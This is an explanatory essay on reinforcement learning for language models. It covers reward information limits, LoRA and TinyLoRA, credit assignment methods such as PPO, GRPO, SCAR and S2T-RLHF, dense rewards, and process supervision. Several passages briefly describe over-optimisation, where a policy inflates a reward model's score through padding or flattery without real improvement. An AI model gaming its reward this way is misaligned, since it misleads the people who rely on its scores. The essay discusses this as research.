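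They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and on the harder competition problems of MATH. The reward was 1 for a correct result. With a well-chosen learning rate, rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, which adjusts all 8 billion parameters. In supervised fine-tuning on large sets of demonstrations, LoRA kept pace with full fine-tuning at first but then fell behind, apparently because its low-rank corrections had reached their capacity.

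The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each. The resulting 320,000 scores could carry at most 320,000 bits of information. The rank-1 correction had 3 million parameters, which at 2 bits each could store about 6 million bits, nearly twenty times as much as the scores could carry.

This count ignores the millions of tokens in the answers, and Thinking Machines give a short derivation to justify that. In the policy gradient, an answer's update is its advantage times $S$, the gradient of its log-probability. Once the policy is fixed, $S$ depends only on what the model happened to write, and the model would have written it whichever answers counted as right. All the information about the reward therefore enters through the advantage:

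$$I(\text{update}; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(\text{advantage}).$$

The left side is the information the update carries about the reward rule $R$, given everything that happened earlier in training. The right side is the average information in the advantage, which is at most 1 bit for a pass-or-fail score.

The experiment fits the bit count but doesn't confirm it, because a rank-1 correction might have been enough for richer feedback too. Gernitis tested this on a model with 1.7 billion parameters in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 student project at Stanford. Rank 1 matched full fine-tuning both with one score per answer (55.0% against 55.3% on held-out problems) and with a reward on every token (42.7% against 42.0%). Gernitis concludes that the bit count is the wrong explanation.

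The test was too small to support that conclusion. Each run generated 1,600 answers of at most 1,536 tokens, fewer than 2.5 million tokens in all. A rank-1 correction to a model of that size has about 1.1 million parameters, which can store about 2.2 million bits. Even at one bit per token, the dense rewards would barely have filled that capacity. The accuracies also come from only 100 test problems, which leaves an uncertainty of about five percentage points.

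Parameter counts are an imperfect measure of capacity. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) found that LoRA trained stably across a range of low ranks but collapsed abruptly at high ones, even with larger batches. Higher rank gives LoRA more room for information, so the collapse shows that room is not all that matters.

### Thirteen parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, shrank the correction much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, builds it from directions that the model already contains. A standard decomposition picks out the strongest directions of each weight matrix, $W \approx U\Sigma V^\top$, and fixed random matrices $P_i$ recombine them:

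$$W_{\text{new}} = W + U\Sigma M V^\top, \qquad M = v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_uP_u.$$

Training adjusts only the $u$ numbers $v_1, \dots, v_u$, and every matrix in the model can share them. The model was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the task was GSM8K.

| Trained parameters | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
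| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen 16-bit parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The run scored about 90,000 answers, so the finished update could hold less than 1% of the maximum information the scores could have carried. It was certainly too small to store the results of 7,500 training problems. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) formalises this argument, using TinyLoRA's short updates to derive guarantees about accuracy on problems outside the training set.

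The 15-point gain overstates what the model learned about arithmetic. In another comparison in the same paper, which used a different evaluation set-up, the untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K, and a 13-parameter update trained on harder problems raises that to 91.8%. Some of the 15-point gain probably came from learning to present or finish answers as the test required. The harder tests are better evidence. Across six sets of mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with the 13-parameter update and to 55.2% with full fine-tuning, so the tiny update produced about two-thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

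The result also depends on the model. Llama models needed around ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and small models needed more than large ones. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, for example by making its solutions longer. If so, 26 bytes can be enough because the update only has to locate knowledge already in the model.

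Another experiment supports the idea that the change from reinforcement learning is small. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a LoRA correction to copy the token probabilities of models that had already gone through reinforcement learning, using 100 randomly chosen problems. The correction used less than 0.5% of the parameters and matched the accuracy of the full training in all four pairs of models.

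### Why so few bits can change so much

Reinforcement learning works very well, sometimes within a few hundred updates, which is hard to reconcile with how little information the scores provide. The most direct way to explain this is to calculate how many bits the model needs.

Suppose a model passes on a prompt with probability $p$, and training should make it pass every time without otherwise altering its habits. The target policy rules out the failing answers and divides the probability of each passing answer by $p$, so that the total is 1 again. The standard measure of distance between the two policies, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

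$$\sum_{y\ \text{passes}} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{p}\,\log_2\frac{\pi(y \mid x)/p}{\pi(y \mid x)} = \log_2\frac{1}{p}.$$

For the train question, with a pass rate of one in four, this is 2 bits, however long the answers are. The model writes about four attempts for each one that passes, and picking one of four takes 2 bits. Ten thousand such prompts would need at most 20,000 bits, even if practice on one never helped with another. Training could receive up to about 260,000 bits from 32 scores per prompt at 0.81 bits each.

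A human demonstration of the same solution might run to 100 tokens and, at around 1 bit per token, carry 100 bits, most of which concern the writer's phrasing. A 2026 reply to the pessimists rests on this difference. It argues that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning provide a lot of information about every token but little of it bears on success at the task, while all the information in a pass-or-fail score does. Morris and colleagues explain their supervised results in a similar way. A demonstration doesn't show which features matter, so the model has to absorb all of them, and 208 bits can't hold much phrasing. Their comparison is confounded by a second difference, though, because the demonstrations were not the model's own text.

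The same reply cites the experience that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful answers works less well than reinforcement learning, even though every token supplies a target. This is weaker support than it looks, because the model wrote those tokens itself and the only new information is which answers passed. Fine-tuning on freshly sampled passes is a policy gradient with an advantage of 1 for each pass and 0 for each fail. If fine-tuning does worse, it is probably because it ignores the failures and keeps using answers from an earlier version of the model, and the number of bits per token matters little.

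The reply is also strongest when a program can check the result. A human preference label carries less information, and when raters favour long or flattering answers, part of that information reflects length or flattery instead of quality.

What a model learns from one prompt can affect its answers to others. *Leveraged Learning* (Chernowitz, 2026) illustrates this with a learner that must predict the answers to two yes-or-no questions and knows in advance that they differ. Considered separately, the questions carry 2 bits of uncertainty, but only two combinations of answers are possible, so hearing one answer delivers 1 bit and settles both. A pretrained model has many expectations of this kind. If a response that includes an arithmetic check receives a passing score, the update may make checking more likely on thousands of other problems.

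Some of the improvement may not come from the information in the scores. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took publicly released snapshots of OLMo-2-7B from different stages of its training and trained them on arithmetic problems. They used correct scores in some runs and scores set by coin toss in others, and proved that these random scores contained no information about which answers were right. For a snapshot from late pretraining, which started at 2.5% accuracy, correct scores raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 percentage points and random scores by 4.3, so nearly all the improvement came from the information in the scores. But a slightly later snapshot, which had begun to train on more selective, task-focused text, gained an average of 26.8 points from random scores, with four of eight runs ending between 59% and 77.5%.

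Across twelve snapshots from that later stage, the average effect of random scoring ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8. Mao and colleagues think that the prompt alone can draw out useful behaviour, which chance updates then sometimes strengthen. Whatever the mechanism, a rise in accuracy is a poor measure of how much information a model received. Repeating the 13-parameter experiment with random scores would show how much of its result depended on correct scores.

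Ord anticipated part of this. He notes that the bit count is an upper limit on what a model could learn, and that a model may learn much less in either kind of training. Bits also differ in value. Knowing whether a task succeeded is worth more than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on an internet forum. In 2025 he guessed that, because of the shortage, reinforcement learning would deepen the skills developers chose to train but bring fewer unexpected abilities in other areas than pretraining had. The bit count alone can't confirm this, because it doesn't measure how many tasks depend on the same few bits.

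### Scores that carry more than one bit

The limit of 1 bit applies to a score with two possible values. A grade on a five-point scale can carry up to $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits, if all five grades are equally likely and the grader is consistent. A score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

Reinforcement learning also does not have to depend on a score alone. Schulman and colleagues limit their claim to policy-gradient methods and mention an alternative, model-based reinforcement learning, in which the system also learns to predict what it will observe after each action. A coding model could learn in this way from an error message, which may contain hundreds of bits.

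Consider a program that has to pass 20 tests. A single verdict on whether it passed them all carries at most 1 bit of information. The number of tests passed has 21 possible values, so it carries at most 4.4 bits. The full list of results can carry up to 20 bits and requires no extra computation, since the computer has already run every test. But an algorithm that reduces the list to one advantage and applies it to every token discards most of this information. To use the rest, it has to connect each failed test with the lines of code that caused the failure.

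## Why is it hard to tell which part of an answer earned the score?

Suppose an answer consists of 100 yes-or-no choices, and the policy makes each one independently with equal odds. The answer earns 1 if choice 60 is yes and 0 if it is no, and the other 99 choices don't affect the score. The training algorithm receives each answer and its score but not the rule that links them.

### One choice in a hundred

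Each choice has one parameter, which sets the odds of a yes. The policy gradient multiplies the direction that makes each choice more likely by the answer's advantage. Here that direction is +0.5 for a yes and −0.5 for a no. The expected reward is 0.5, so the advantage is +0.5 for an answer that scores 1 and −0.5 for one that scores 0.

The push on choice 60 is therefore always +0.25. A yes gives (+0.5) × (+0.5) and a no gives (−0.5) × (−0.5), so every answer moves the choice towards yes. The value of choice 17 is unrelated to the score, so its push is +0.25 or −0.25 with equal probability, and it drifts at random, as do the other 98 choices.

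After $n$ answers, the pushes on choice 60 add up to $0.25n$. Each of the other choices has typically drifted by $0.25\sqrt{n}$, and the combined length of 99 such drifts is $0.25\sqrt{99n}$. The signal equals the total noise when

$$0.25\,n = 0.25\sqrt{99\,n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = 99.$$

An answer with 1,000 choices would need 999. The drift in the 99 choices matters even though they don't affect this score, because a language model uses the same parameters to produce every token. A random change to how it phrases one answer therefore also changes its answers to other prompts. Developers limit the damage by making small updates or averaging over many answers, but both slow learning.

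Suppose instead that every choice matters, and the score is the number of yeses out of 100. The push on each choice still averages +0.25, but the other 99 choices also change the score, which adds noise of about 2.5 to each push. It again takes 99 answers for the signal on any one choice to match its noise.

A separate score for each choice would remove the noise. In the original example, choice 60 would get its own 1 or 0 and the others would always get 0. The others' advantages would then be zero, so training would change only the probability of choice 60.

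About a dozen scored answers contain enough information to identify the rule, so lack of information isn't the main obstacle. There are 200 possible rules of this kind (100 choices, with either yes or no as the good value), and each one-bit score eliminates about half of the wrong ones. After 12 answers, the chance that any wrong rule remains is about 5%. A learner could find the rule this way by keeping a list of candidates, but the policy gradient needs 99 answers just for the signal to match the noise.

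### Baselines, value functions and groups

The calculation above already uses the simplest remedy, subtracting a baseline equal to the reward expected for the prompt. Without the baseline, an answer that scores 1 makes every choice in it more likely, an answer that scores 0 changes nothing, and the break-even point rises from 99 answers to 199. If the scores were 11 and 10, it would rise to about 44,000, because every answer would make all of its own choices much more likely. The baseline matters a great deal because reward models produce scores with no natural zero. But it is one number for the whole answer, so it can't distinguish the effect of choice 60 from that of choice 17.

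A learned value function, the second network that PPO trains, can assign credit to individual tokens because each token's advantage comes from the change in the predicted score. In the example, a perfect value function would give 0.5 after each of the first 59 choices, then jump to 1 or 0 at choice 60 and stay there. All the credit would go to choice 60, as it would if each choice had its own score.

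The value network learns from the same end-of-answer scores as the policy, so it has to learn that choice 60 matters before it can help. Until then, its estimates are flat and the surprise comes at the end. PPO usually credits a token with later surprises too, but multiplies them by a factor $\lambda$ for every token in between. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists 0.95 as a typical setting. With that setting and a flat value function, a surprise on the last token reaches a token 14 places earlier at half strength and a token 100 places earlier at 0.6%. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 restores full strength but brings back the original noise, because every token then gets the same advantage.

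GRPO and similar algorithms drop the value network and use the group's average score as the baseline, which adjusts automatically to the difficulty of the prompt. A group whose answers all score the same teaches nothing, because every advantage is zero. For $n$ answers and a pass rate $p$, the probability of such a group is

$$p^n + (1-p)^n.$$

The chance that eight answers all pass or all fail is under 1% at a pass rate of 50%, 43% at 10% or 90%, and 92% at 1% or 99%. A group in which every answer passes is as useless as one in which every answer fails, even if the answers differ greatly in clarity or sound reasoning.

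Group comparison gives every token in an answer the same advantage, even when the answers' scores differ, so the break-even point of 99 answers applies to it too.

### Paying out the score along the way

A reward model gives a whole answer one score, but its calculations may contain information about which parts produced that score. Several methods use this information to divide the score among the tokens without collecting new human labels.

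*RED* (2024) uses one of the simplest rules, crediting each token with the change in the reward model's score when that token is added. Suppose the reward model gives the train question a score of 0.2 before any answer, then 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3 after the first, second and third sentences of the wrong answer. The credits are +0.3 for the true sentence, −0.4 for the false one and −0.4 for the wrong total. They add up to −0.5, which is the final score minus the prompt's score.

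Extra rewards can easily change what a model learns. A bonus of 0.1 for every line of working, for example, would teach it to write unnecessary lines. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that one kind of extra reward is safe. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, rely on this theorem. Assign a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every partial answer $s$, and add to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

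$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, normally 1 for text. Any policy that is optimal with the extra reward is then also optimal without it. When $\gamma = 1$, this is because the intermediate potentials cancel over a whole answer, leaving the last potential minus the first. The last is zero by convention and the first depends only on the prompt, so the extra reward changes the total reward of every answer to a prompt by the same amount. In *RED*, the potential is the reward model's score for the partial answer.

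The theorem guarantees only that the reward model's ranking of answers stays the same. That ranking may still be wrong, and a training run of limited length may not reach the best policy.

Chan and colleagues call their method Attention Based Credit. Reward models are transformers, which form their output as a weighted combination of information from all the tokens. The method averages these attention weights across the last layer's attention heads and uses them to divide the final score among the tokens. If the final score is 10 and a token has a weight of 0.3, that token receives 3. This requires almost no extra computation. But attention weights are never negative, so every token's credit has the same sign as the final score. A false sentence in an answer with a positive score therefore receives a positive reward too.

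*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allows negative credit by using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. The rule adds the pieces of an answer one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each piece with the average change in score it causes. Suppose a useful explanation scores 4 alone, a rude remark scores −2 alone, and the two together score 3. The explanation adds 4 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its credit is 4.5. The remark adds −2 if it comes first and −1 if it comes second, so its credit is −1.5. The two credits add up to 3, the score of the whole answer.

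An exact calculation must score every subset of the pieces. Ten sentences have 1,024 subsets, and 100 tokens have about $10^{30}$. So for longer answers, the method uses phrases or sentences as the pieces and approximates the calculation by treating distant groups of pieces as single blocks. It replaces missing pieces with blanks. In one example, a film review described scenes as disturbing to sit through but part of a moving story. The method gave "moving" a credit of +4.0 and the words about sitting through the scenes negative credit.

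Both papers also tested the simplest alternative, which divides the reward equally among all tokens. The table shows average rewards, which are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Source | Score at the end | Equal shares | Shares from the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | Chan and colleagues | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | Chan and colleagues | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
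| Dialogue | Chan and colleagues | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |
| Positive film reviews | Cao and colleagues | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | Cao and colleagues | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Dialogue | Cao and colleagues | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

The reward model's shares gave the highest reward in every row. Equal shares, which contain no information about which tokens mattered, produced 86% of the gain in the first dialogue experiment. This is probably because of the fading described above, since giving some of the reward early gets it to tokens that a surprise at the end would barely reach.

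In the second dialogue experiment, however, equal shares did worse than a single score at the end. The film reviews showed the reverse, with equal shares doing worse in the first experiment and better in the second. The two groups used the same code for these tasks, but Chan and colleagues averaged the reward over the course of training, while Cao and colleagues measured it on test prompts after training. For dialogue, both results could hold if equal shares speed up early learning but level off at a lower reward. That wouldn't explain the film review results, so the effect of equal shares alone is still unclear.

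### A gap in the guarantee

Chan et al. and Cao et al. both use the shaping theorem to argue that their methods leave the best policy unchanged. A simpler argument is that the shares of each answer's score add up to the original score, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

But the training algorithm may not use the total reward. Policy-gradient algorithms normally credit a token only with rewards assigned to that token or later ones, on the assumption that a token can't affect earlier rewards. Attention shares and Shapley values break this assumption, because the reward they assign to an early token depends on the final score, which in turn depends on everything written afterwards.

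Suppose the reward model's attention in the 100-choice example falls entirely on choice 41. Choice 41 then gets the whole reward, and choice 60, the only one that matters, gets none and never improves. Real attention is more spread out, and both methods can hold back part of the reward until the end, which guarantees that late tokens get some credit. Chan and colleagues' experiments worked well without holding back any reward, so the problem may be small in practice. *RED* avoids it because each credit depends only on the text so far.

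However, *RED* has to score unfinished answers, and reward models are trained on finished ones. Shuyuan Zhang, a lead author of *SCAR*, warns in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) that scores for partial answers can therefore be inaccurate, and presents the Shapley method as the solution. But that method scores answers with blanks, which are also unlike the training data. It also doesn't suit a verifier that reads only the final result, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge.

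### Fewer and larger pieces

Another approach is to divide the credit among fewer decisions. *MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) groups tokens into blocks called macro actions, usually of five tokens each. The model still writes one token at a time, but training treats each block as a single decision with one value estimate and one advantage. A 100-token answer then becomes 20 decisions. With $\lambda$ at 0.95, a surprise at the end would reach a point 20 decisions back at 36% of its strength, compared with 0.6% for a point 100 decisions back.

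On summaries of Reddit posts, a 2-billion-parameter model trained with the method took 1,700 updates to reach the reward that ordinary PPO reached in 3,700. Human judges preferred its summaries to those from ordinary PPO 74% of the time, and the figure for a 7-billion-parameter model was 69%. In dialogue, the figures were 52% and 56%. Each comparison used only 50 prompts, so a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The method also helped when the reward came from a compiler instead of a reward model. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 9.5% of programming problems on the first attempt, compared with 7.0% under ordinary PPO.

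Chai and colleagues also varied the block size. For summaries, treating the whole answer as one block gave the highest reward, so making no distinctions within the answer worked better than using the value network's token-by-token estimates. When GPT-4 judged the summaries, though, blocks of five did best. For dialogue, blocks of ten did best. These results suggest that finer credit helps only if it is accurate enough.

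Chen and colleagues build S2T-RLHF (sentence-to-token RLHF) on that idea. They argue that people judge answers by their claims and sentences, so dividing a noisy score among single tokens asks for more detail than the labels contain. Their method works in two stages:

1. For each sentence, it makes up to three variants by deleting one word at a time and records how much the reward model's score changes. It uses these changes to estimate the sentence's influence, then divides the score among the sentences by a bargaining rule that keeps one sentence from taking nearly everything.
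2. A small network, trained along with the policy, divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

The resulting weight $w_t$ then scales the advantage of the whole answer:

$$A_t = A\left[(1-\lambda') + \lambda'\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{w_t}{\bar w}\right)\right].$$

Here $\bar w$ is the average weight, $\lambda'$ sets how much the weights matter, and "clip" keeps the ratio within fixed limits. If $\lambda'$ is 0.5, a token with twice the average weight gets 1.5 times the answer's advantage, provided the limits allow it. Because this method multiplies advantages instead of distributing rewards, neither the shaping theorem nor the conserved total guarantees that the best policy stays the same. The multiplier is positive as long as the limits are, so training still pushes down the probability of a good sentence in a poor answer.

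The tests used a 9-billion-parameter model and dialogue prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. S2T-RLHF itself took 21.2 seconds per update.

| Compared with | S2T-RLHF preferred | Other preferred | Other method's seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 53.0% | 36.5% | 11.7 |
| Attention Based Credit | 51.5% | 38.0% | 13.2 |
| SCAR | 48.1% | 43.1% | 27.0 |

All methods made the same number of updates, but ordinary PPO could have made 1.8 times as many in the time S2T-RLHF took, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better for a fixed amount of computing. The bargaining rule contributes little. When Chen and colleagues gave every sentence an equal share instead, the model still beat ordinary PPO by 51.4% to 38.8%.

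### Does redistribution help?

The best-supported benefit of spreading rewards across an answer is steadier learning. Chan and colleagues forced their film-review model to write answers of different lengths, from 20–30 tokens up to 140–160. With a single score at the end, runs failed more often as the answers grew, while all the methods that gave rewards along the way remained stable, including the one that split the score equally. Splitting the score according to attention also reached ordinary PPO's best reward in fewer than half the updates. They didn't search extensively for settings that would have stabilized the ordinary runs, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

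However, redistributing a reward model's score adds no human judgment. It can only draw on what the model has already learned. If the model has learned that choice 60 matters, assigning the reward there removes the noise from the other 99, which can help a lot. But if raters favoured long answers, the model may have learned to score padding highly, and token-level credit will identify the padding just as efficiently.

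Dividing a score can also magnify random errors. Suppose that each score from the reward model, for a whole or partial answer, has an independent error of about 0.5. A token's credit in *RED* is the difference between two such scores, so its error is about 0.7. If the token's true effect is 0.05, the error is 14 times as large. The errors largely cancel when the credits are added up over the whole answer, but an algorithm that relies on individual credits will act on the errors before they cancel.

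In a training run that fits this concern, Chen and colleagues raised the learning rate to about three times its usual value. Under both Attention Based Credit and SCAR, the reward fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run while the policy kept moving away from its starting point. S2T-RLHF remained stable. This single illustrative run at an aggressive setting can't show how often such collapses happen. At the usual learning rate, S2T-RLHF had moved further from the starting model by late training than ordinary PPO had.

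The rewards in these experiments also exaggerate the benefit, because they come from the same reward model that guided the training, and a policy can raise that score without improving (over-optimisation). The reward model had agreed with human raters on about 74% of held-out pairs. SCAR raised the average reward for summaries from 1.60 to 4.35, but an AI judge preferred its summaries to those of ordinary PPO only 61% of the time. The summaries probably did improve, but by much less than the rewards suggest.

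### Partial credit that adds information

Dense rewards can do more when they contain new information about the task. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained models on the same tasks with either a sparse or a dense reward. One task was to produce a particular line from the film *Forrest Gump*. The sparse reward required the exact line. The dense reward was 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's text into the target. If the target is "box of chocolates", the answer "box of chocolate" gets 0.94 from the dense reward and 0 from an exact match.

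The other task was a competition problem, to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The expression factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$. One factor is zero for 67 pairs and the other for 51, and both sets include $(0,0)$, so the answer is 117. The sparse reward was 1 for 117 and 0 for anything else. For the dense reward, an AI judge checked for five milestones, such as finding the relations between $x$ and $y$ or removing the double count. The milestones were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, with later progress earning more. An answer of 118, which counts $(0,0)$ twice, earned 0.6, and the correct answer earned 1. Looping or badly formatted answers lost points.

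| Task | Model | Success before training | After sparse rewards | After dense rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film line | Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Film line | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Film line | Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Film line | Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Integer pairs | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |

The rise from 10.2% to 92.2%, far larger than anything redistribution achieved, came from giving failed answers different scores. It didn't come from locating credit within an answer, since both dense rewards were still one number per answer. At a pass rate of 3.9%, all the answers in a group of eight fail 73% of the time, and the model learns nothing from such a group under the sparse reward. Under the dense reward, an answer that factors the equation scores higher than one that doesn't, even when both fail.

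The extra information came from someone who knew the solution and wrote the milestones for this one problem, and the experiment tested the model on the same problem. It therefore shows how much a model can gain from good partial credit, but not that anyone could supply it cheaply for thousands of problems.

Clay and colleagues conclude that dense rewards can teach behaviour that the starting model almost never produces. But every model that began with a measured success rate of zero also ended at zero. One of these was a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that they had first trained to avoid the correct solution to the integer problem. Under the dense reward, its average score rose to about 0.6, the most an answer can earn without being correct, but its success rate stayed at zero.

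## Is it worth having people mark each step?

Partial credit worked very well on the integer problem, but someone had to write milestones for that one problem. Marking the steps of ordinary answers gives similar information and applies more generally, because a person who can follow an argument can say where it first goes wrong. DeepMind tested this on mathematics in 2022, as did OpenAI in 2023.

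### From marks to a score

The model writes each step on its own line, and a labeller judges the lines in order. In the train answer that ends in 155, the labeller would accept "From 14:45 to 16:45 is 120 minutes", reject "From 16:45 to 17:10 is 35 minutes" and stop. The labeller then doesn't have to decide whether the last line, which correctly adds a wrong number, is wrong. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) gives this ambiguity as the reason for recording only the position of the first error.

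Developers use the marks to train a process reward model. It takes the question and the answer up to the end of a step, then predicts how likely that step is to be correct. OpenAI's version predicts a single token after each step, so ordinary next-token training is enough, and one pass over a finished answer gives a probability for every step.

Comparing whole answers requires one number per answer. OpenAI multiplied the step probabilities:

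$$\text{score}(y) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_K$$

Here $K$ is the number of steps and $p_k$ is the predicted probability that step $k$ is correct. The product estimates the probability that the whole argument is sound. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a product of 0.82. If one of them drops to 0.30, the product falls to 0.25, while the average is still 0.91. However, the product is biased against long answers. Twenty steps at 0.98 give 0.67, even though each step is just as likely to be correct. Using the lowest step probability instead avoids this bias, and it worked almost as well in OpenAI's tests.

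### DeepMind's comparison, 2022

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used a 70-billion-parameter model and the school math problems of GSM8K. Labellers saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's answer, and marked the first major mistake, defined as a false statement or a step that someone would have to undo to reach the right result. They produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 answers.

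Few people could do the job well. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed a qualifying test that required three correct judgments out of four. Four of those 21 later disagreed too often with other people, so the project threw out their work, which made up 21% of the training labels. The remaining labellers chose the same first mistake 92% of the time.

The annotators found it harder to judge answers that reached the right result, where any mistake tends to be subtle. They agreed 87% of the time on whether such an answer contained a mistake. But most of these answers were sound, so two people who nearly always said "no mistake" would also agree often. Allowing for that, the annotators' agreement was only about a third of the way from chance to perfect.

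The experiment measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong result. Reasoning error is the share of correct results reached through at least one wrong step, as in "From 14:45 to 16:45 is 130 minutes. From 16:45 to 17:10 is 15 minutes. 130 + 15 = 145." A verifier would pass this solution because its final answer is correct.

Uesato and colleagues found that final-answer error was similar under both kinds of supervision. When a reward model helped choose among 96 answers to each problem, the error was 16.6% for a model trained on final results and 14.8% for one trained to imitate human solutions. Reasoning error differed much more. It was 12.4% at best for training directly on final results, and 3.8% for their best model trained with step labels.

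However, the 3.8% model also started from supervised fine-tuning on human-written solutions, while the 12.4% model was given only five such solutions, as examples in its prompt. The table shows the two differences separately. The low end of each range includes only mistakes that both labellers saw, and the high end includes mistakes that either saw.

| Starting point | Source of reward | Reasoning error (range) | Final-answer error |
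|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | Final results | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) | 16.6% |
| Five examples | Reward model trained on final results | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) | 13.8% |
| Human solutions | Final results | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) | 14.2% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on final results | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) | 12.7% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) | 12.9% |

The source of the reward made no measurable difference to reasoning error among the models that started from human solutions. The human solutions, rather than the step labels, therefore seem to account for most of the gap between 12.4% and 3.8%.

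Part of the explanation is that the reward model trained only on final results also learned to judge steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-result labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it was easier for the model to recognise a sound step than to work out the result. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer.

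*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formalizes that warning. It proves that a model trained to predict outcomes accurately must encode information about the steps if the outcome depends closely on them. The guarantee weakens when success depends only loosely on whether each step is correct.

### OpenAI's 800,000 labels, 2023

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 and the harder competition problems of MATH. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, with neutral meaning valid but making no progress. They could see the correct final answer but no worked solution, so that they wouldn't favour one method. To join the main phase, a labeller had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

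The PRM800K project collected 1,085,590 step labels. About 800,000 labels on 75,000 answers remained after quality checks and unfinished work were removed, and these make up the dataset. At an assumed 20 seconds per step, all the labels collected would have taken one person about 6,000 hours, or three working years. The 75,000 answers are 1.4% of the number scored in DeepSeek's later training run, so even human marking on this scale could only supply training data for a reward model.

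In an early phase, labellers judged several alternatives for every step and spent much of their time on long, repetitive answers. In the main phase, they saw whole answers and stopped at the first step they marked negative. Lightman and colleagues also chose this rule to keep the comparison with outcome supervision fair. Step labels and outcome labels both mark whether an answer contains a mistake, and step labels add only where the first one is. The two kinds of label also take a similar amount of work when nobody can look up the result, because a person has to find a mistake before calling an answer wrong.

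Marking each step can provide much more information than a pass-or-fail score. Suppose an answer has ten steps and the first mistake is equally likely at each. In a failed answer, the location of that mistake carries $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits. With a pass rate of 50%, a pass-or-fail score carries 1 bit on average, and adding the location raises this to 2.7. With a pass rate of 5%, the score carries 0.29 bits, and adding the location raises this to 3.4, twelve times as much. Step marks therefore add the most information on hard problems, where most answers are already expected to fail.

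Lightman and colleagues generated 1,860 answers to each of 500 held-out problems and used the step-trained reward model to pick one answer per problem, a method called best-of-N selection. Its picks were correct on 78.2% of the problems, more than with an outcome-trained reward model or majority voting. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 answers each, the step-trained model scored 72.9%, the outcome-trained model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

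The two reward models had trained on different answers, so the project ran a more controlled comparison on smaller models. The large step-trained reward model replaced the human labellers, marking either individual steps or whole answers. Given identical answers, small reward models learned more from step marks at every dataset size. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimated that the advantage of step marks in the main experiment was worth about eight times the training compute, not counting the cost of the labellers.

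Lightman and colleagues also saved labour by choosing which answers to have marked. They favoured convincing wrong answers, meaning those with a wrong result that the current reward model rated highly. The reward model must be wrong about at least one step in such an answer, so marking its steps is sure to correct an error. From the simulation in which a model did the labelling, they estimate that each label chosen this way is as useful as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen answers. When they also retrained the model that selected answers between rounds of the simulation, training became unstable and the results were no better.

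The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI used a stronger model, harder problems and about 80 times as many step labels as DeepMind. In OpenAI's simulations, a small amount of step supervision performed about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, which is roughly the comparison DeepMind made. Step supervision's advantage appeared as the number of step labels grew.

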